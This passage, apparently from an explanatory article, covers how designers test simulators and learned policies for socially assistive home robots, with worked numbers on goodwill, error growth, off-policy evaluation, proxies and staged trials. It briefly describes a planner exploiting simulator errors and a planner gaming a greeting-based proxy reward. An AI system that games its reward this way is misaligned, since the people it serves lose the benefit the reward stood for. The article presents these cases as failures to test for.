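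The researchers then predicted the ratings of people whose data they had left out. On a scale from 0 to 1, their best model for the household robot had an average error of 0.158, compared with 0.182 for a model with a single level of trust for all tasks and 0.249 for one in which trust never changed. These averages include ratings made before the demonstrations, so they only partly measure how well the models predicted changes in trust.

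Trust carried over mainly between similar tasks. After the demonstrations, people's trust in the household robot differed by 0.28 points out of 7 between the task they had watched and another of the same kind, and by 1.78 points between the watched task and one of a different kind. People who have come to trust a robot's tablet reminders may therefore not yet trust its advice about exercise.

These two studies show that researchers can test forecasts of how people will respond to chosen actions. But the forecasts covered a game or a single laboratory session, and neither study involved a socially assistive robot or an effect that takes weeks to appear.

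### When one number is wrong

A simulator can be right about nearly everything and still lead to the wrong policy. In the walking example, a push had a 20% chance of costing the man's goodwill. Suppose the chance is 5% instead and nothing else changes. With a discount factor of 0.95 and low goodwill still worth 6, always pushing now has the value:

V(high) = [0.8 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6] / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) = 1.085/0.0975 = 11.13

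A robot could also push while goodwill is high and offer when it is low. The value of this mixed policy follows from two equations:

V(high) = 0.8 + 0.95[0.95V(high) + 0.05V(low)]

V(low) = 0.2 + 0.95[0.10V(high) + 0.90V(low)]

These give 13.04 for high goodwill and 9.92 for low. The table compares the three policies, starting from high goodwill.

| Policy | A push costs goodwill 5% of the time | A push costs goodwill 20% of the time |
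|---|---|---|
| Always push | 11.13 | 8.08 |
| Always offer | 11.07 | 11.07 |
| Push while high, offer when low | 13.04 | 9.19 |

If the simulator uses 5% and the real figure is 20%, the robot will choose the mixed policy and get 9.19 instead of the predicted 13.04. It would have got 11.07 by never pushing. The opposite error loses about as much, because the robot will never push and will get 11.07 when the mixed policy would have got 13.04. The best policy changes when the chance is about 11%, so a useful test has to establish whether the man's real figure is above or below that.

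### What a two-week pilot can show

Suppose a designer has the robot push one man every day for 14 days. He starts with high goodwill, and the designer can somehow see whether he loses it. If each push carries a 5% risk of that loss, the chance that he shows none over the 14 days is 49% (0.95¹⁴). If the risk is 20%, the chance is 4% (0.80¹⁴).

A pilot with no loss of goodwill is therefore fairly good evidence against a 20% risk. It is weaker evidence against a risk near 11%, because about one pilot in five would still show no loss at that level. The designer learns even less if the man does lose his goodwill, because this happens in 51% of pilots when the risk is 5% and in 96% when it is 20%.

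More participants would make it easier to tell the two risks apart. With ten men, at least three would keep their goodwill in 94% of pilots if the risk were 5%, but in fewer than 1% if it were 20%. This assumes that all ten men have the same risk and that the designer can observe goodwill directly. In a real pilot, the men's risks would differ, and the designer would have only a record of their walks and replies.

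At the 5% risk, a man will take an average of 9.3 walks during the 14-day pilot if the robot always pushes him, compared with 7.9 if it always offers. Over 60 days, the averages are 27.5 with pushing and 32.6 with offering. Even with a thousand men, the pilot would measure the early advantage of pushing very precisely but miss the later reversal.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Designers use simulation to look beyond the end of a pilot, but each simulated day starts from the result of the day before, so errors carry over. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) gives a limit on the total. If the model is wrong by at most e in one step, the error after K steps is at most:

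e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹)

The number L sets how an existing error changes from one step to the next. It is below 1 if differences fade, as when a bad mood returns to normal by itself. It is above 1 if they feed on themselves, for example when an irritated man ignores prompts and the robot responds with more of them. Suppose a simulator is wrong by 0.01 a day on a ten-point scale of engagement:

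| How errors carry over | Largest error after 7 days | Largest error after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| They fade (L = 0.9) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| They persist (L = 1) | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| They grow (L = 1.05) | 0.08 | 3.54 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart after a week, but after two months the simulator is still accurate in the first case and may be useless in the last. The ADAPT simulator is designed to fit the first case, whether or not real patients' irritation fades.

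Planning makes these errors worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that a planner that optimises against an imperfect model may choose actions that succeed only because the model is wrong. For example, if a simulation wrongly predicts that a woman will never tire of a particular joke, a good planner will have the robot tell it every day.

One remedy is to keep simulated runs short and start each from a state observed in a real person. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this approach for learned simulators in general. A home robot could restart its simulated user every evening from what happened that day. This limits accumulated error, but a one-week run cannot reveal an effect that takes two months to appear. Another remedy is to predict the user's state in two months directly, without simulating the days in between. This avoids accumulating errors from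 day to day, but the designer needs records from people who have lived with the robot for two months.

### What simulation does well and badly

Simulation is very good at finding faults in the robot's own software, such as a reminder that goes out at nine in the evening instead of nine in the morning, or a learning program that swings between constant prompting and silence. It can also compare policies fairly under stated assumptions, as the ADAPT simulations did before any heart patient used the learning system.

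Simulators are also useful after a trial. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes a phone app that kept adapting its behaviour during a study. Afterwards, the researchers fitted a model to each of 72 participants and reran the trial in simulation, partly to check whether the app's apparent learning could be due to chance.

Simulations are weak at predicting slow effects that no one has measured. *reBandit* (2024) based its simulator for a cannabis-use app on a 30-day study of 70 people, so the simulator had no data on the second month of use. Designers can still vary their assumptions about such effects, as Liu and colleagues did with burden, but this only shows which assumptions affect the results.

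Rare breakdowns are also easy to miss, both in simulation and in small trials. Suppose that each month, in one home in 200, the robot upsets someone so badly that they need a carer's help. A three-month trial in 20 homes would have a 74% chance of recording no such case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cautions that a lack of recorded harm may reflect limited exposure, cautious use or luck.

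Homes also change, for example when a daughter moves in, a hospital stay breaks a routine, or someone moves the robot behind an armchair. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that private homes differ in layout, lighting and clutter, keep changing, and have very little technical support on site. A simulator could include such changes if its designer thought of them, but there are seldom data on how the person would then react to the robot.

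A new kind of policy may provoke reactions that no earlier policy did. People who received suggestions at random might respond differently to a robot that has learned to speak when they feel lonely. They may find it kinder, or notice the pattern and resent it. Zhao argues that more of a policy remains untested the further it departs from past practice.

Language models might be able to fill these gaps because they were trained on text about so many people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists a study in which GPT-4 predicted the effects of treatments in 70 survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.94 with the real effects. However, the correlation would be just as high if every predicted effect were only a quarter of the real one. An error of that size would matter in the walking example, where the best policy depends on whether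 the risk is 5% or 20%.

Surveys also end after a few questions, whereas burden builds up over weeks. *Wrong Together* (2026) cites comparisons in which simulated users were more cooperative than people and less ready to disengage. A robot trained on such users would probably prompt people too often. Asking several language models may not help, because they can all give the same wrong answer.

A better check is to run the same systems with simulated and real people and compare the results. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) did this for five AI interviewers, using simulated participants and 15 studies with 450 real people. For home robots, the comparison would have to last months.

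### Randomising the prompts

A robot can test its own simulator by choosing some prompts at random. Jiang and Wang propose an experiment of this kind for negotiation software, though they have not yet run it. Adapted to a care robot, it would have these steps:

1. Choose a moment, such as half an hour before lunch, and two fixed actions, such as a spoken invitation and silence.
2. Prepare three predictors from other people's data. One uses only the person's history, one only the action, and one both.
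3. Record all the forecasts, then let a coin toss choose the action.
4. Compare the forecasts with what the person does.

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if she goes to lunch and 0 if she does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if she goes and 0.49 if she does not. The predictor that uses both history and the action has to beat the history-only version to show that knowing the action helps, and the action-only version to show that knowing the person helps too.

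This tests only the next response. To test a delayed effect, the robot would also have to record a forecast for four weeks later, and the random difference in treatment would have to be large enough to affect the outcome by then. Micro-randomised trials usually measure a narrower effect. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) defines the effect of a prompt as the difference it makes at one decision point, when earlier treatment was randomised as usual in the trial and no further prompts are given until the outcome is measured. This is the effect of one more prompt on someone used to the trial's schedule, so it does not show what would happen if the robot prompted every day.

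Researchers can estimate longer effects from the same trials. Qian (2025) developed a method for this in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* and found that prompts early in a study had a stronger long-term effect than later ones. If robots' prompts follow the same pattern, designers should randomise from the first week, because data from people who have had the robot for six months may not apply to newcomers. To learn how the burden of prompts accumulates, they should also randomly assign whole households to few or many prompts for several months.

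### Estimating a new policy from old data

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to people whose treatment resembled what the new policy would choose. Each day's weight is the probability that the new policy would choose the action taken, divided by the probability that the old policy would. A person's overall weight is the product of their daily weights.

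Suppose a trial prompted people at random on half of all days, and the new policy would prompt on 60%. A day with a prompt has a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a day without one has a weight of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. These weights multiply across days, so after many days a few people have very large weights and most have almost none. If the new policy prompted every day, only people who happened to get a prompt every day would count.

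| Length of data | People out of 1,000 that the estimate is effectively based on, for 60% prompting | People who match prompting every day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 760 | 1 in 128 |
| 14 days | 577 | 1 in 16,384 |
| 30 days | 308 | 1 in about a billion |
| 180 days | About 1 | Essentially none |

The method does not need a model of trust or burden, and its estimates are right on average if the probability of each recorded choice is known. But over a long horizon, the estimates can vary so much that they are useless. The method worked for the fractions game, where all four results of the live test fell within the predicted ranges, because there were only six choices. Carers' records are less suitable, since nobody knows how likely a carer was to prompt on a given morning.

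*Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluated a program that chooses practice puzzles. Full importance sampling over 256 puzzles was impractical, so the researchers reduced the variation by looking at 32 steps and dropping the weights for earlier choices. This also biased the estimate. For a care robot, the same shortcut would ignore how a month of different prompts had changed the person, which is the effect the designer wants to measure.

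### Short-term proxies

Designers who cannot wait six months often use a proxy, an early measurement that stands in for a later result. A proxy can mislead a planner even if it rises with the later result in ordinary life. In the walking example, today's walk is a poor proxy for later walks because a push increases walking today but reduces it later.

A good proxy must reflect the harm as well as the benefit. With the original 20% risk, a week of pushing and a week of offering produced almost the same number of walks. The man's morning greeting would have been more informative than the number of walks, because at the rates assumed earlier, the chance of a curt answer on the eighth morning is 52% after a week of pushes and 24% after a week of offers.

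Someone still has to check whether curt answers lead to fewer walks in real life. This requires at least one long trial in which researchers randomise the treatment and measure both the proxy and the later result. The trial should also test the kind of policy the designer plans to use, because a planner rewarded for friendly greetings may learn to elicit them without getting anyone to walk. As Zhao notes, silence may be a sign of disengagement, so a designer who leaves out missing answers could remove the best evidence of burden.

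### From simulation to the home

Staged testing exposes people to a new policy gradually. Zhao recommends moving from simulation and old data to silent operation, then to limited use, and finally to a controlled trial. For a home robot, a reasonable sequence would be:

1. Test the policy on simulated users with weak, medium and strong delayed effects, and drop it if it fails badly with any of them.
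2. Put the robot in a few homes with a simple fixed rule in control. The new policy runs silently and records what it would do and how it expects the person to respond.
3. Let the new policy make a few low-risk choices, with some randomisation, a daily limit on prompts and a carer who can stop it.
4. Compare the new policy with the fixed rule in randomly assigned homes for at least as long as the delayed effects should take to appear.
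5. Keep checking after launch, and repeat the earlier steps after a major change to the software.

In the silent stage, the robot can score its forecasts only for actions that the fixed rule takes. If the rule never prompts after dinner, the forecasts for after-dinner prompts remain untested.

The trial should measure more than the reward. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend recording false alarms per day, recovery time after faults, and staff workload. The trial should also track dropouts, because if people who dislike the robot return it in the second month, average satisfaction among those who remain will rise.

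### After the robot leaves

Some effects can't be seen while the robot is working. For the man whose robot tells him which tablets to take, one simulator might model his skill at choosing them as falling by 3% a day, and another as staying constant. Both would reproduce his perfect record with the robot's help. But after 30 days, the first would predict that he can choose the right tablets by himself 24% of the time, and the second 60%.

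A supervised test without the robot can distinguish between the two simulators. Over five mornings, the first predicts about one success and the second predicts three. One man's results would be weak evidence, but results from 20 people would usually show clearly which prediction is closer. The designer should record both predictions beforehand, so that nobody can adjust a simulator afterwards and claim that it predicted the results.

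For slower changes, such as contact with friends, the follow-up has to last longer. A withdrawal trial like the one with Qrobot, but with older adults, should continue for several months after researchers remove the robot. It should also include people who never had one, so that ordinary decline isn't mistaken for an effect of the robot.
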